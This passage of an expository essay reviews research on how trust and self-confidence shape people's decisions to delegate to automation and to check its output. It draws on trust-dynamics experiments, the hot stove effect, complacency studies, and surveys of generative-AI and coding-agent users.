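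The 29 percent figure comes from simulated operators. It implies that the real operators did not behave like people who began with very little self-confidence, perhaps because they had practised manual control during training. It does not show how long low self-confidence would last in a real person.

If people try a task before looking at the machine's answer, their evidence about their own ability depends less on how often they use the machine. Participants in the study by He and colleagues did this with logic problems. If people also learn the correct answer afterwards, each problem gives them evidence about both themselves and the machine, though this means doing the work twice.

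### The hot stove effect

Research on organisations has found the same kind of trap without assuming any difference in initial opinion. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) showed that people and organisations that repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, which they call the hot stove effect. The bias arises because people who underrate an option avoid it and so don't discover their mistake, whereas those who overrate it keep choosing it and learn that they were wrong.

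*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proved that the bias remains even if people only try an option less often after a bad start, rather than avoiding it completely. Its example can be adapted to a machine. Suppose each use of the machine gets a score for how much better or worse it turned out than working by hand, and the true average score is zero. A person tries the machine twice. If the average of the two scores is positive, she uses it ten more times, and if it is negative, she uses it only once more. Then she averages all her scores.

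Suppose her first two scores average +1. They add up to 2, and the next ten should add nothing on average, so her final average should be about 2/12, or 0.17. If the first two average −1, she uses the machine only once more, and her final average should be about −2/3, or −0.67. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but a bad start affects the final average far more. If single scores have a standard deviation of 1, the mean final average across people is −0.14, and 58.7 percent of people conclude that the machine is worse than working by hand. If people stopped using the machine immediately after a bad start, the mean would be −0.24.

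Denrell found the same bias in people who give more weight to recent results, using an equation of the same form as the one for operators' trust in the pasteurization plant. Perfectly rational learners who use Bayes' rule and start with an accurate picture of how good such machines generally are will have beliefs that are right on average. But when the scores and starting beliefs are both normally distributed, most of these learners still end up thinking the machine is worse than average, while a minority overrate it by more.

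The hot stove effect is larger when results vary more, because an unlucky start can then be worse. It fades as people gain experience, even slowly. It should therefore be strongest when a machine's results are erratic and a doubtful person hardly ever uses it.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes experiments in which trust fell more after an automation failure than it rose after a success. Gao and Lee's equations treat rises and falls alike, and Denrell's example treats good and bad results alike, so both probably understate how easily an early failure puts real people off, and therefore how much a small difference in initial trust can grow.

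Joan starts with a slightly low opinion, whereas the people in Denrell's example of the hot stove effect start with no opinion and are misled by a few unlucky results. In both cases the error lasts because the person stops using the option and so sees no results that could correct it. The hot stove effect also predicts that people will tend to underrate whichever option they have stopped using.

People who overrate themselves keep doing the task, but they discover their mistake only if they learn whether their answers were right. Without that feedback, the overconfidence that Caplin and colleagues found could persist.

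### When the difference disappears

If the controller is worse than the operator, people like Ruth find out by using it. Suppose its capability is 0.4 instead of 0.8. Ruth still switches it on, but her trust falls to 0.565, 0.51 and then 0.469. With a threshold of 0.1, she then returns to manual control, which Joan has used all along. In this example, the two operators keep opposite habits only if the controller is the better choice, and Joan does worse as a result. This assumes that Ruth notices the controller's mistakes, which she may not do if she trusts it too much to check.

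A large difference in capability can also lead Joan to switch to the controller, but only if she can see it. Suppose her own capability is 0.3, although she believes it is 0.6. As she works by hand, her self-confidence falls to 0.525 and then 0.45. Her trust in the controller is still 0.58, so her gap is now 0.13, and she switches. If she is right about her own capability, however, she keeps working by hand and never learns whether the controller's capability is 0.8 or 0.99, so it doesn't affect her choice.

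The starting mode can matter more than initial trust. If operators have a threshold of 0.1 and the plant starts under automatic control, Joan's gap of −0.02 is too small to make her switch the controller off. She sees it work, and her trust rises along with Ruth's. If the plant starts under manual control, Ruth's gap of 0.02 is too small to make her switch the controller on. Both then work by hand and learn nothing about the controller.

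Someone else can also make the choice for them. *Hot Stove Effect*, a web summary of this research, points out that people often try things they would otherwise avoid because their friends do them or their boss tells them to. An employer who requires everyone to use new software for a week gives the doubters evidence they would not have collected themselves.

A required trial can lower trust if it is too short. Suppose Joan has to use the controller once, and a fault reduces its performance to 0.2 that time. Her trust drops from 0.58 to 0.485, and her gap to −0.115. She then goes back to manual control. If her boss had kept the controller on for several more trials, the good ones would have outweighed the fault.

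Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning also reduces the bias, because it makes people slower to drop an option after a poor start. But it also makes them slower to drop bad options. A rule that everyone must use new software for a year will help people who underrated a good program, but it will waste the time of people who were right about a poor one.

Random variation in a person's own attitudes can have the same effect as a required trial. On some days Joan may feel less sure of herself, or more curious about the controller, and switch it on. How often this happens depends on how large the variation is compared with her threshold. In Gao and Lee's simulations, the noise in trust and in self-confidence seems to have had a standard deviation of 0.1 each. (Their paper gives this figure as the variance, but their threshold of 0.27 works out only if it is the standard deviation.)

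With that much noise, Joan's gap would rise above 0.27 on about 4 percent of occasions. She would probably try the controller within a few dozen steps, see that it works and mostly stay with it. With a fifth of the noise and a threshold of 0.1, her gap would be high enough for her to try the controller on only about one occasion in 8,000, so her initial doubts could last her whole career instead of briefly delaying her. Nobody has measured which case is closer to real work.

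### Watching a system before using it

In both required trials and lucky impulses, people give the machine real work before they trust it. They can avoid that risk if they can watch the machine first. The bookkeeper could run new software on last month's invoices, which she has already sorted and the accountant has corrected. A plant could display the settings its controller would choose while an operator runs the process by hand. Both approaches make evidence about the machine's performance mode-independent, so people can get it without delegating real work.

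Watching an automated system doesn't always show whether its choices would have worked better. An operator can see that the controller would have set the steam pump higher than she did, but the display can't show her how the juice would have turned out. Watching works better for invoices, because each has a correct category no matter who sorts it, but a clerk would need to check enough of them to judge the software. If she tried ten and the software happened to get four wrong, she might dismiss a program that is right 80 percent of the time, and the hot stove effect would begin before she had used it for any real work.

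Hearing about a system from other people is a weaker substitute for using it, because what they say may be wrong. Lee and See describe a 1995 study by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller on warning systems. People usually respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this effect. If Ruth tells Joan that the controller works well, she could correct Joan's doubts or just as easily pass on her own mistaken opinion.

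Some evidence suggests that initial differences in trust narrow when everyone sees the same machine. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) reports an experiment in which people rated their trust in driving automation at each intersection. Their initial ratings varied widely. As the automation performed reliably, average trust rose and the ratings became less uncertain, as in the last column of the table for Ruth and Joan.

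The rating scale may explain part of this, since people whose trust is already high have little room to raise it. Trust then dropped sharply once people saw the automation make errors, and the ratings became widely spread again. People can evidently draw different conclusions from the same failure, so showing them how the automation performs won't always make them agree.

### A similar divide when skills change

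Small initial differences can also grow when no evidence is hidden, because delegation can change a person's skill. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a person who does some tasks herself and delegates the rest to an AI. She always responds to the true difference in performance, but her skill improves when she practises and decays when she delegates.

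Let θ now stand for her skill, a for the AI's skill and p for the share of tasks she delegates, all between 0 and 1. The two equations are

rate of change of skill = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

rate of change of delegation = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, the term with 1 − p is what she learns from the tasks she does herself, and the term with Δ is what she forgets because of the tasks she delegates. In the second, delegation rises when the AI is more skilled than she is and falls when it is less skilled. The constant Δ sets how fast she forgets, and κ sets how fast she changes how much she delegates. The factors outside the brackets keep skill and delegation between 0 and 1.

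Suppose she and the AI both have a skill of 0.5, and Δ is 2. The dividing line is then at delegating a third of tasks. If she begins by delegating 30 percent, practice makes her slightly better than the AI, so she delegates less and practises more, until she does everything herself with full skill. If she begins by delegating 37 percent, her skill falls below the AI's, so she delegates more and practises less, until she delegates everything and has no skill left.

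The feedback makes these two cases diverge. If she kept delegation fixed at 30 or 37 percent, her skill would settle at about 0.54 or 0.46, and the small initial difference would stay small. Huang and Vishnoi also simulated random noise in how people adjust their delegation, and the two opposite outcomes still occurred when the noise was moderate. A more capable AI lowers the dividing line, so more people end up delegating everything.

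Showing people how well the AI performs would not close this divide, because the person who has stopped practising is already right that it now performs better than she does. She would need to practise by hand, and her results might be worse while she did. In Ruth and Joan's case, however, the one who delegates is better off, and the other only needs to see what the controller can do.

Huang and Vishnoi have not tested their model on people. To test it, they propose recording how much people delegate over many tasks and occasionally giving them a task to do alone, so that researchers can track skill and delegation separately.

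## How long initial trust lasts in experiments

The example of Ruth and Joan depends on several claims, and a study can support one without supporting the others. The weakest is that people who trust a system more at the start are more likely to use it the first time. A stronger one is that what people see early on affects how much they trust and use the system long afterwards. The strongest is that a tiny difference in initial trust can leave two people with permanently different habits, because one of them stops seeing what the system can do.

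Most of the relevant experiments study early experience rather than initial trust. Someone who watches a system fail on its first ten trials has a reason to doubt it, whereas Joan doubted the controller before she had seen it do anything. It also matters whether people could see how well a system worked when they weren't relying on it. If they always could, Lee and See's loop cannot explain why differences in their trust persisted.

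### Systems that start badly

Lee and See's closest evidence was Fox and Boehm-Davis's finding that people continued to distrust automation that performed badly at first and then improved. Fox (1996) describes the plan for this work in *The Effects of Information Accuracy on User Trust and Compliance*. Drivers in a simulator would reach ten forks on each of four trials. At each fork, one branch would be congested and the other clear, and a dashboard device would recommend one of them. For one group, the device would be right 40 percent of the time on the first trial, then 60, 80 and 100 percent. A second group would get the same levels in reverse order, and a third would get 60, 40, 100 and 80 percent.

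A driver in this design finds out whether the advice was right even if she ignores it, because if she takes the other branch and ends up in traffic, the device was right. So if the published study kept to the plan, people who had stopped following the advice still saw it improve, and a lack of evidence cannot explain why they kept doubting it. They may have been slow to change their minds.

The bad start was also extreme, because a device that is right 40 percent of the time is worse than a coin toss when there are only two branches. Lasting distrust after such a start is weak evidence about people whose trust differs only slightly before they begin.

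In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues changed an aid's reliability more gradually. Participants judged whether a picture made of small blue and orange squares, split 51 to 49, was mostly blue or mostly orange. An automated aid gave its recommendation first, and then the picture appeared for 1.2 seconds. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 percent in steps of ten points for 53 people, and fell from 100 to 50 percent for another 45. Everyone rated their trust and self-confidence every ten trials.

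Trust fell in both groups, and it kept falling among the people whose aid was improving, even as the aid became perfect. Their accuracy rose along with the aid's, so they must have followed its advice at least some of the time while saying they trusted it less.

In this experiment, participants saw the aid's recommendation on every trial but never learned whether it was right. They could only compare it with their own impression of a difficult picture. Suppose a participant would be right 70 percent of the time without help, and her mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. An aid that is right half the time will agree with her on 50 percent of pictures, and a perfect aid will agree with her on 70 percent, so the perfect aid will seem wrong 30 percent of the time. If she were right 90 percent of the time without help, agreement would rise from 50 percent with the first aid to 90 percent with the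 perfect one, and the difference between them would be much easier to notice.

That may be why trust followed the aid's reliability more closely when self-confidence was higher, provided that the more confident people were also better at the task. Rittenberg and colleagues suggest that confident participants felt better able to judge the aid. They also cite a 2023 study by Williams and colleagues, in which trust predicted use of automation only when self-confidence was high. If that result holds generally, a small difference in initial trust should matter most among fairly self-confident people.

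Poor evidence might explain why trust failed to rise, but not why it fell, since even the less able participant would have agreed with the aid more often. Boredom over 300 trials might explain the fall, but a second experiment counts against this. In that experiment, 49 people used an aid whose accuracy started at 70 percent, reached 100 percent in the fourth block of 50 trials and stayed there. Their trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off.

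In the first block, these 49 people had trusted their aid less than the people with the 50 percent aid trusted theirs. Yet their trust was the one that grew, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that early trust determines how trust develops later. The comparison is weak, though, because the researchers recruited the 49 separately instead of assigning people to groups at random. The 49 also saw 150 trials of perfect advice, while the other group saw only 50, so more good experience, and not only a better start, could explain the rise.

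### Changing what people expect beforehand

A description of a system can change people's trust in it before they have used it. In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) tested this with a system that automatically controls a car's speed and its distance from other vehicles. They gave each of 51 people one of three descriptions: a realistic one that listed every way the system could fail, an idealised one that listed none, and an incorrect one.

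Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports that an idealised description raised trust only temporarily. Trust declined steadily as people ran into limitations they hadn't been told about. People who began with an incomplete or mistaken understanding of the system developed a realistic one through experience, but the more they had to revise their understanding, the less they trusted and accepted the system.

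So the description did have an effect after the first encounter, but in the opposite direction from the example of Ruth and Joan. A more favourable start led to disappointment. Lee and See mention a similar result from Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people who expected automation to be perfect stopped using it once they found that it wasn't. Ruth and Joan both underrated the controller at first, so anything they saw of it would have been a pleasant surprise. Someone who overrates a machine at first is disappointed by what they see, and using it more makes that happen sooner.

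Drivers can see how well cruise control works only while it is on, so a doubtful driver who never switched it on would be in Joan's position. But the groups' understanding of the system converged, which suggests that drivers in all of them got enough experience of it to correct their first impressions. The results therefore cover people who have the evidence, not those who avoid it.

Researchers have also compared drivers who already trusted automated driving with drivers who did not. The trusting drivers spent more time on other activities and less time watching the road, but trust rose in both groups. Initial trust apparently affected how people behaved with the system, but the drivers were not randomly assigned their levels of trust, so other differences between the groups could also explain their behavior.

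### How trust changes after each outcome

If people learn at different rates from the same events, their trust could diverge even when nothing is hidden. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* measured changes in trust trial by trial in 75 people. Participants first looked at 150 pictures. On each of 40 later trials, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, saw an automated aid's recommendation, and made a final choice. After learning whether that choice was right, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the participant.

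| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Good advice raised trust more when people had first been wrong (1.9 points) than when they had already been right (1.2 points). Bad advice lowered trust several times as much as good advice raised it. Trust fell most when people gave up a right answer after bad advice, and less when they kept it. People who gave up a right answer lost only slightly more trust than people who were wrong both before and after bad advice, and this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

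These averages imply that two people could come to trust the same aid by different amounts. Suppose the aid is right on 74 percent of trials, and each person ends up with the right answer whenever she or the aid had it. The first person would be right on 90 percent of trials by herself. Her trust rises by an average of 1.27 points after good advice and falls by 3.75 after bad advice, so it drops by about 4 points over 100 trials. The second would be right on only 60 percent of trials by herself. Her trust rises by an average of 1.48 points after good advice and falls by 3.90 after bad advice, so it rises by about 8 points over 100 trials.

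The calculation is rough, because changes in trust must get smaller near the ends of the scale and because it applies differences between one person's good and bad trials to two different people. But it shows how trust can diverge even when all the evidence is visible. If the more able person knows how able she is, she has more self-confidence as well as less trust, and both make her less likely to delegate. The researchers conclude that trust and self-confidence are probably not independent, contrary to Lee and Moray's finding in the pasteurization plant.

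The feedback loop did not contribute to these results. Participants saw the aid's advice on every trial, and because there were only two pictures to choose from, they could tell whether the advice was right once they learned whether their final choice was correct.

### Bayesian decision makers, disbelievers and oscillators

An average can also hide quite different responses to the same machine. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) sorted 130 people by how their trust changed over 100 trials. They did a tracking task while watching for threats, helped by a detector that announced "Danger" or "Clear" and was right on between 62 and 70 percent of trials.

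The largest group was 91 "Bayesian decision makers", who revised their trust roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes and kept it fairly high. Another 25 people were "disbelievers", who had low trust throughout. The other 14 were "oscillators", whose trust ratings swung up and down so much that the researchers found them hard to predict.

Like Joan, the disbelievers had low trust, but theirs stayed low even though they got feedback after every trial and could see how the detector was doing. Their low trust may also have been justified. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* cites an analysis of earlier studies which found that automated aids tend to help only when they are right at least 70 percent of the time, and can do harm below that. The "Bayesian" label describes how people's trust changed, and a person can update sensibly and still trust a mediocre detector too much.

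Disbelievers scored higher on neuroticism than the other groups and had lower expectations that autonomous systems would improve their work. They were also the least inclined to expect automation to be nearly perfect. This fits the idea that low expectations can last, but doesn't show that the expectations caused the low trust, since the same temperament could produce both.

Disbelievers are also hard to identify in advance. When researchers used seven such characteristics to predict people's types, their best models classified 19 of the 26 people in a test group correctly (73 percent). Calling everyone a Bayesian decision maker would have been right for about 18 of them.

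### Does a trusting disposition wear off?

Some people are more inclined than others to trust machines in general, and this disposition is one source of initial trust. Its influence should fade if experience corrects first impressions. Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues, in *Do you still trust me?* (2020), cite a study by Merritt and Ilgen (2008) in which people's disposition to trust affected how trustworthy they thought an automated system was before they used it, but not after long exposure to it.

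The picture experiment, which had 75 participants, gives some evidence to the contrary. Before starting, participants filled in a questionnaire about how readily they trusted automation. Among people whose aids were equally reliable, those who scored ten points higher on the questionnaire trusted their aid about 4.5 points more after the 40th trial. For comparison, a ten-point difference in the aid's reliability went with about a 13-point difference in trust.

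According to the trust equation from the pasteurization experiments, an initial difference should have almost disappeared by then. With k at 0.5, a ten-point difference falls to about 0.01 points after ten trials if everyone sees the same performance. Perhaps people learned much more slowly than that, since they made all 40 choices in about ten minutes. Or people with different dispositions may have thought the same record deserved different amounts of trust. Some could also just give high ratings to everything.

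There was no sign that the difference grew. The researchers found that disposition had no significant effect on how much trust rose or fell after each trial.

Disposition might matter more when something goes wrong. Gibson and colleagues had 49 students lend money to a "runner", either a humanoid robot or another person, who collected boxes in a maze and promised to repay the loan plus half the earnings. The runner kept this promise for three rounds, paid back too little for the next two, and then kept it again. Students rated their trust after every round.

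Trust rose for three rounds and dropped sharply after the first broken promise, by similar amounts for the robot and the person. It dropped less among students who were generally more inclined to trust other people, although this inclination had not clearly predicted their trust at the beginning.

That result only just reached statistical significance (t = 2.07), and Gibson and colleagues tested several traits against several features of each student's ratings, which makes a chance finding more likely. The experiment also gave every student evidence in every round, because even the most suspicious had to lend at least a dollar and then found out exactly how much came back.

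For the loop to work, a disposition would also have to affect what people do. Hass (2019), in *Can I Get a Second Opinion?*, examined this with a medical screening task in which people could use automation to help them decide. Their personal characteristics predicted their attitudes of trust but did not significantly predict how much they used the automation. Similarly, Ranes and colleagues found that aviators' general inclination to trust automation did not predict how often they switched it on.

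A general trait only roughly predicts how much someone trusts a particular system on the first day, so initial trust could still affect first use. But we probably can't use a personality questionnaire to predict which of two new users will switch a machine on.

### Trust that diverges within teams

*Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams* (Renata and Lee, 2026) makes the most direct claim that trust diverges in practice, specifically in teams. Renata and Lee distinguish convergent trust, which reaches much the same level wherever it starts, from contingent trust, which can end up at a different level after a small disturbance. They argue that researchers have assumed convergence partly because studies last only hours or days. Team members' views would have more time to diverge on a long space mission.

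In Renata and Lee's simulation, each team member gets some experience of the automation, and members take turns talking to one another. Members did not end up with similar levels of trust, which Renata and Lee say is consistent with data from human participants.

The result makes divergence more plausible, but it isn't a test of Lee and See's loop. When people talk about a system, one person's doubts can spread to someone who has seen it work well, so conversation could make their trust diverge even if all of them could watch the automation. To keep trust in line with what the automation can do, Renata and Lee suggest structured discussions after each task or displays that show everyone the same feedback.

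### An experiment that would test the loop

None of these experiments varied whether people could see a machine's work when they did the task themselves, and the loop depends on this. A small change to the task that Biswas and colleagues used with an AI assistant would test it. A random half of the participants would still see the AI's answer after answering a question themselves, as everyone did in the original study. The other half would see only their own answer and the correct one. The AI would be better at the task than nearly all of the participants, who would be free to choose on every question whether to answer it themselves.

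The researchers would also have to change initial trust without changing the AI. They could truthfully tell some participants about a test on which the AI had done well, and others about a test on which it had done slightly worse. Participants would rate their trust and self-confidence before the first question, so the researchers could check that the descriptions had changed trust but not self-confidence.

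If the loop explanation is right, the difference in trust should shrink among people who always see the AI's answers but persist among those who see them only when they delegate. If it persists equally in both groups, slow learning or habit is a better explanation. If it disappears in both, people probably try the AI on a whim often enough to find out how good it is.

The researchers would also compare how widely trust varied within each group at the end, because averages can hide a split. Hiding the AI's answers should produce more people at the two extremes of trust, even among participants who had all read the same description.

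On Gao and Lee's curve, Ruth's and Joan's chances of choosing the machine first differed by only about five percentage points. An experiment would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small. About 60 people in each group would be enough if the descriptions moved the gap between trust and self-confidence to +0.1 in one group and −0.1 in the other, but the experiment would no longer be testing a very small initial difference.

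A cheaper experiment would randomly assign half of the participants to use the AI for the first ten questions and the other half to answer them alone, then let everyone choose. This would show whether first use has lasting effects, but not whether a slight difference in initial trust affects first use. Patton's warehouse experiment varied the order in a similar way, but all her students tried the job both with and without the alert before they chose, so they all had evidence about the alert.

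A one-hour laboratory experiment also can't show that a habit is permanent. *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* followed 15 drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control through ten drives on real roads. A test of the loop could likewise bring people back for several sessions and require everyone to use the AI for a while in the last one. If the doubters' trust then caught up with everyone else's, it had been low because they lacked evidence. If it stayed low even as they watched the AI do well, it had another cause.

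## Deciding whether to check the output

Ruth sees the controller's work because she uses it, but she may notice only that the plant is running and miss the controller's mistakes. Anyone who delegates must therefore also decide whether to check what the machine has done. Trust and self-confidence affect this decision differently from the decision to delegate.

### When a check is worth the effort

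A bookkeeper who has let software sort an invoice gains from checking it only if the software was wrong and she notices. A simple model can illustrate her decision, though people needn't calculate it consciously. She should check when

(1 − t) × d × L > c

Here t is how reliable she believes the software is, so 1 − t is her estimate of the chance of an error. She believes she has a chance d of catching an error if she checks. L is the loss from an error she misses, and c is the cost of checking.

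Suppose software files a user's invoices. A misfiled invoice takes her 100 seconds to correct later, checking one takes 3 seconds, and she thinks she would catch 80 percent of errors. If she believes the software is right 95 percent of the time, she expects each check to save 4 seconds of correction time, which is more than the check takes, so she checks. If she believes it is right 98 percent of the time, she expects to save only 1.6 seconds, so she doesn't. The dividing line is 96.25 percent, so a small difference in trust can determine whether someone checks every invoice or none.

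Trusting the software too much wastes her time. If she believes it is right 98 percent of the time but the true figure is 90, each check would save her an average of 8 seconds, not the 1.6 she expects. After subtracting the time a check takes, she loses 5 seconds per invoice by skipping it, or 25 minutes over a batch of 300.

The model leaves out the mistakes that checking can introduce. If the software is right 95 percent of the time and she wrongly changes 2 percent of the correct entries, she loses an average of 1.9 seconds per invoice. That cuts the saving from 4 seconds to 2.1, so the check is no longer worth the 3 seconds it takes.

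### Why the gap does not settle it

Among people who trust a system equally, those most willing to delegate tend to see the least reason to check its output. Self-confidence discourages delegation, but it can make checking seem more worthwhile, because people who think they are good at a task usually expect to recognise a mistake in it. Suppose d equals self-confidence and two bookkeepers both trust the software at 0.95. The first rates herself at 0.97 and would rather sort by hand. If her employer makes her use the software, she expects each check to save 4.85 seconds, so she checks. The second rates herself at 0.50 and is glad to delegate, but she expects each check to save only 2.5 seconds, so she doesn't check.

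The gap between trust and self-confidence can't predict checking by itself, because the same gap can go with very different expected savings:

| Trust | Self-confidence | Gap | Expected saving from a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 1.76 seconds |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 seconds |

Both of these people would delegate, but only the second would check, mostly because of the difference in trust. With trust at 0.98, even someone certain of catching every error would expect to save only 2 seconds by checking. With trust at 0.90, anyone with self-confidence above 0.30 would check.

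Being able to check the output can also change whether a person delegates. Suppose a bookkeeper trusts the software at 0.80 and herself at 0.90. She expects to lose 10 seconds per invoice to errors if she sorts by hand and 20 if she uses the software without checking. If she checks the software's output and catches 80 percent of its errors, the expected loss from errors falls to 4 seconds. The check takes another 3, for a total of 7. Delegating is then the better choice even though she trusts herself more than the software, and this is before counting the time she saves on sorting.

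People may be less willing to delegate when they lose the chance to check the output. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people which of three AI advisors, if any, they would use for various imagined tasks. Participants rejected all three in 12 percent of choices about consulting an advisor and in 38 percent of choices about letting one act for them. The missing review is only one possible reason for this difference, because an advisor that acts can also do more damage.

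Treating d as self-confidence is a simplification, because doing a task and spotting errors in it are different skills. Someone who couldn't write a letter in French might still notice that the prices in it are wrong. People also distinguish between confidence in an answer and confidence in their ability to verify it. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people solving problems in three waves. For one problem, confidence in the solutions was 81 percent, but confidence in verifying them was 64 percent.

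### Failures that operators miss

Experiments with simulated plants provided early evidence that trust reduces checking. In two experiments that Muir and Moray published as *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), operators monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. Lee had found the same in his fourth pasteurization experiment. Closer monitoring could also reduce trust. Muir and Moray's operators lost trust at any sign of incompetence, even when it did not affect the plant's overall performance, so those who watched most closely had the most chances to lose trust.

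Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied how people monitor an automated system while doing other work. Forty people spent four half-hour sessions in a flight simulation, tracking a target and managing fuel by hand. An automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and participants had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

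After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than people whose routine alternated in reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues called this poor monitoring complacency. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently. In the model's terms, the extra tasks make checking less worthwhile, because people have to look away from the target to look at the gauges.

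In the NASA report *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, Prinzel (2002) describes a 1997 follow-up with the gauges in the middle of the screen. People still missed failures, so the display's position was not the main problem. He also notes that when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people had monitored equally poorly whether it was high (87.5 percent) or low (56.25 percent).

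The model doesn't easily explain this result, because a routine that misses almost half of all malfunctions gives people far more reason to check than one that misses an eighth. Perhaps people who weren't looking never found out how bad the routine was, or perhaps any steady performance, good or bad, makes people less watchful. Parasuraman and colleagues favored the second explanation, concluding that consistency mattered more than the level of reliability.

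A general inclination to trust automation doesn't predict poor monitoring either. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by the same three researchers, who measured this inclination with a questionnaire they called a complacency scale. When the automation's reliability was constant, people with high scores detected 53.4 percent of the failures, compared with 18.7 percent for people with low scores. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do.

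### Confident monitors who refused help

Prinzel tested whether people's confidence in their own monitoring affects how well they monitor. His 30 participants, mostly student pilots, did a monitoring task and then answered a questionnaire about it. He used their answers to divide them into a more confident half and a less confident half. The two halves had done the task equally well, so the difference in confidence did not reflect a measured difference in skill.

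The participants then did the flight simulation. Prinzel scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The more confident half scored 0.89 and the less confident half 0.74. The less confident half did particularly badly when the routine's reliability was constant, the condition that had produced complacency in the earlier experiments.

Participants could also hand the tracking task to the automation when the work became heavy. Of the less confident participants, 87 percent did so, compared with none of the more confident, who rated their workload as higher. Prinzel calls self-confidence a "double-edged" sword because the people who were best at catching the automation's failures also chose not to hand over the task.

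Prinzel adds that the less confident participants did better than the others under heavy workload, but he reports no comparison of detection at the two workload levels. Refusing help may have had no downside for the confident participants except extra effort. The detection score also measures how well people caught failures, not how often they looked, so the confident half might have looked no more often than the others but paid more attention when they did. Prinzel couldn't assign confidence at random, so some other trait, such as conscientiousness, could have produced both the confidence and the better detection.

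### Why sparse checking can be optimal

Neville Moray argued in 2003 that missing a failure does not prove an operator is complacent. An operator with several displays can look at only one at a time, so she would miss some failures even if she divided her attention perfectly. To show that people are complacent, he argued, researchers have to work out how often an ideal operator would check the automation and then show that people check it less often. An operator who checks more often than the ideal also makes a mistake, because she neglects her other work.

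Prinzel's version of the simulation illustrates the point. The program reset any failure that participants hadn't noticed within ten seconds. To be sure of seeing every one, they would have had to look at the gauges at least every ten seconds, or 60 times in a ten-minute block. The more reliable routine left only two failures per block for them to find. Someone who looked every 20 seconds would catch about half of the failures with half as many looks, which could be sensible if the other tasks mattered as much. (The instructions told participants to give all three tasks equal attention.)

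Moray's objection is less convincing when it comes to explaining the differences between conditions. The routine with constant low reliability left seven failures per block, so each look was three and a half times as likely to find one as with the more reliable routine. An ideal operator who knew this would look more often, but people caught no larger a share of the failures. The alternating routine left about four and a half failures per block on average, and people detected them better than when there were seven. The operators could still have been looking as often as they should, but only if they didn't know these failure rates.

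### What knowledge workers report

Similar beliefs seem to matter in office work. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. Participants reported whether they had thought critically about each task and how confident they were in the AI and in themselves. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more self-confidence reported more.

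The survey also measured people's confidence that they could evaluate the AI's output, which is the closest match to d. Akgun and Toker (2026) point out in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* that this confidence was also associated with more critical thinking, while general trust in generative AI did not predict critical thinking. As with the complacency scale, people's general attitude to the technology poorly predicted what they did on a particular task.

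Workers also explained what stopped them from thinking critically, and their reasons roughly match the terms of the model. Some didn't realise they needed to, as if the chance of an error were zero. Others were short of time, which made checking harder to justify, or were working in an unfamiliar field, where they would have struggled to recognise or fix a mistake. Workers were also more likely to rely on the AI for routine or low-stakes tasks, where an error does less harm.

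But the survey relied on people's own accounts, and it counted more than checking as critical thinking. Setting clear goals and refining prompts also counted, so a worker could report a lot of critical thinking without verifying any facts. The survey also can't show whether confidence in the AI affected checking or the reverse. People who check an AI's work find its mistakes, which could lower their confidence in it.

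Self-confidence can reduce checking when it is confidence in the answer itself. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023) reviews research in which ease of processing made people more confident that information was accurate. As their confidence rose, they spent less time thinking and changed their minds less often. A worker who reads a fluent summary may feel sure of the answer without being any better at catching errors. In the model, her confidence in the answer raises t, so she checks less, whereas confidence in her ability to catch errors raises d and leads her to check more.

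Some people say they check out of habit, whatever they think of the system. In a survey of chatbot users reported in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68 percent said they always verified factual content, and 52 percent said they always verified numbers. Only 8.5 percent said they rarely verified anything. One participant usually trusted the chatbot's responses but still checked every one. People who check as a rule may keep checking even as their trust rises.

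However, people may overstate such good habits. A review of studies on AI advisors, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), criticises researchers for often not measuring verification or relying on self-reports instead of observed behaviour.

### How people supervise coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for the user's permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. Most commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Some of the rejected plans may also have been sound, since a user can reject a plan because she prefers another approach.

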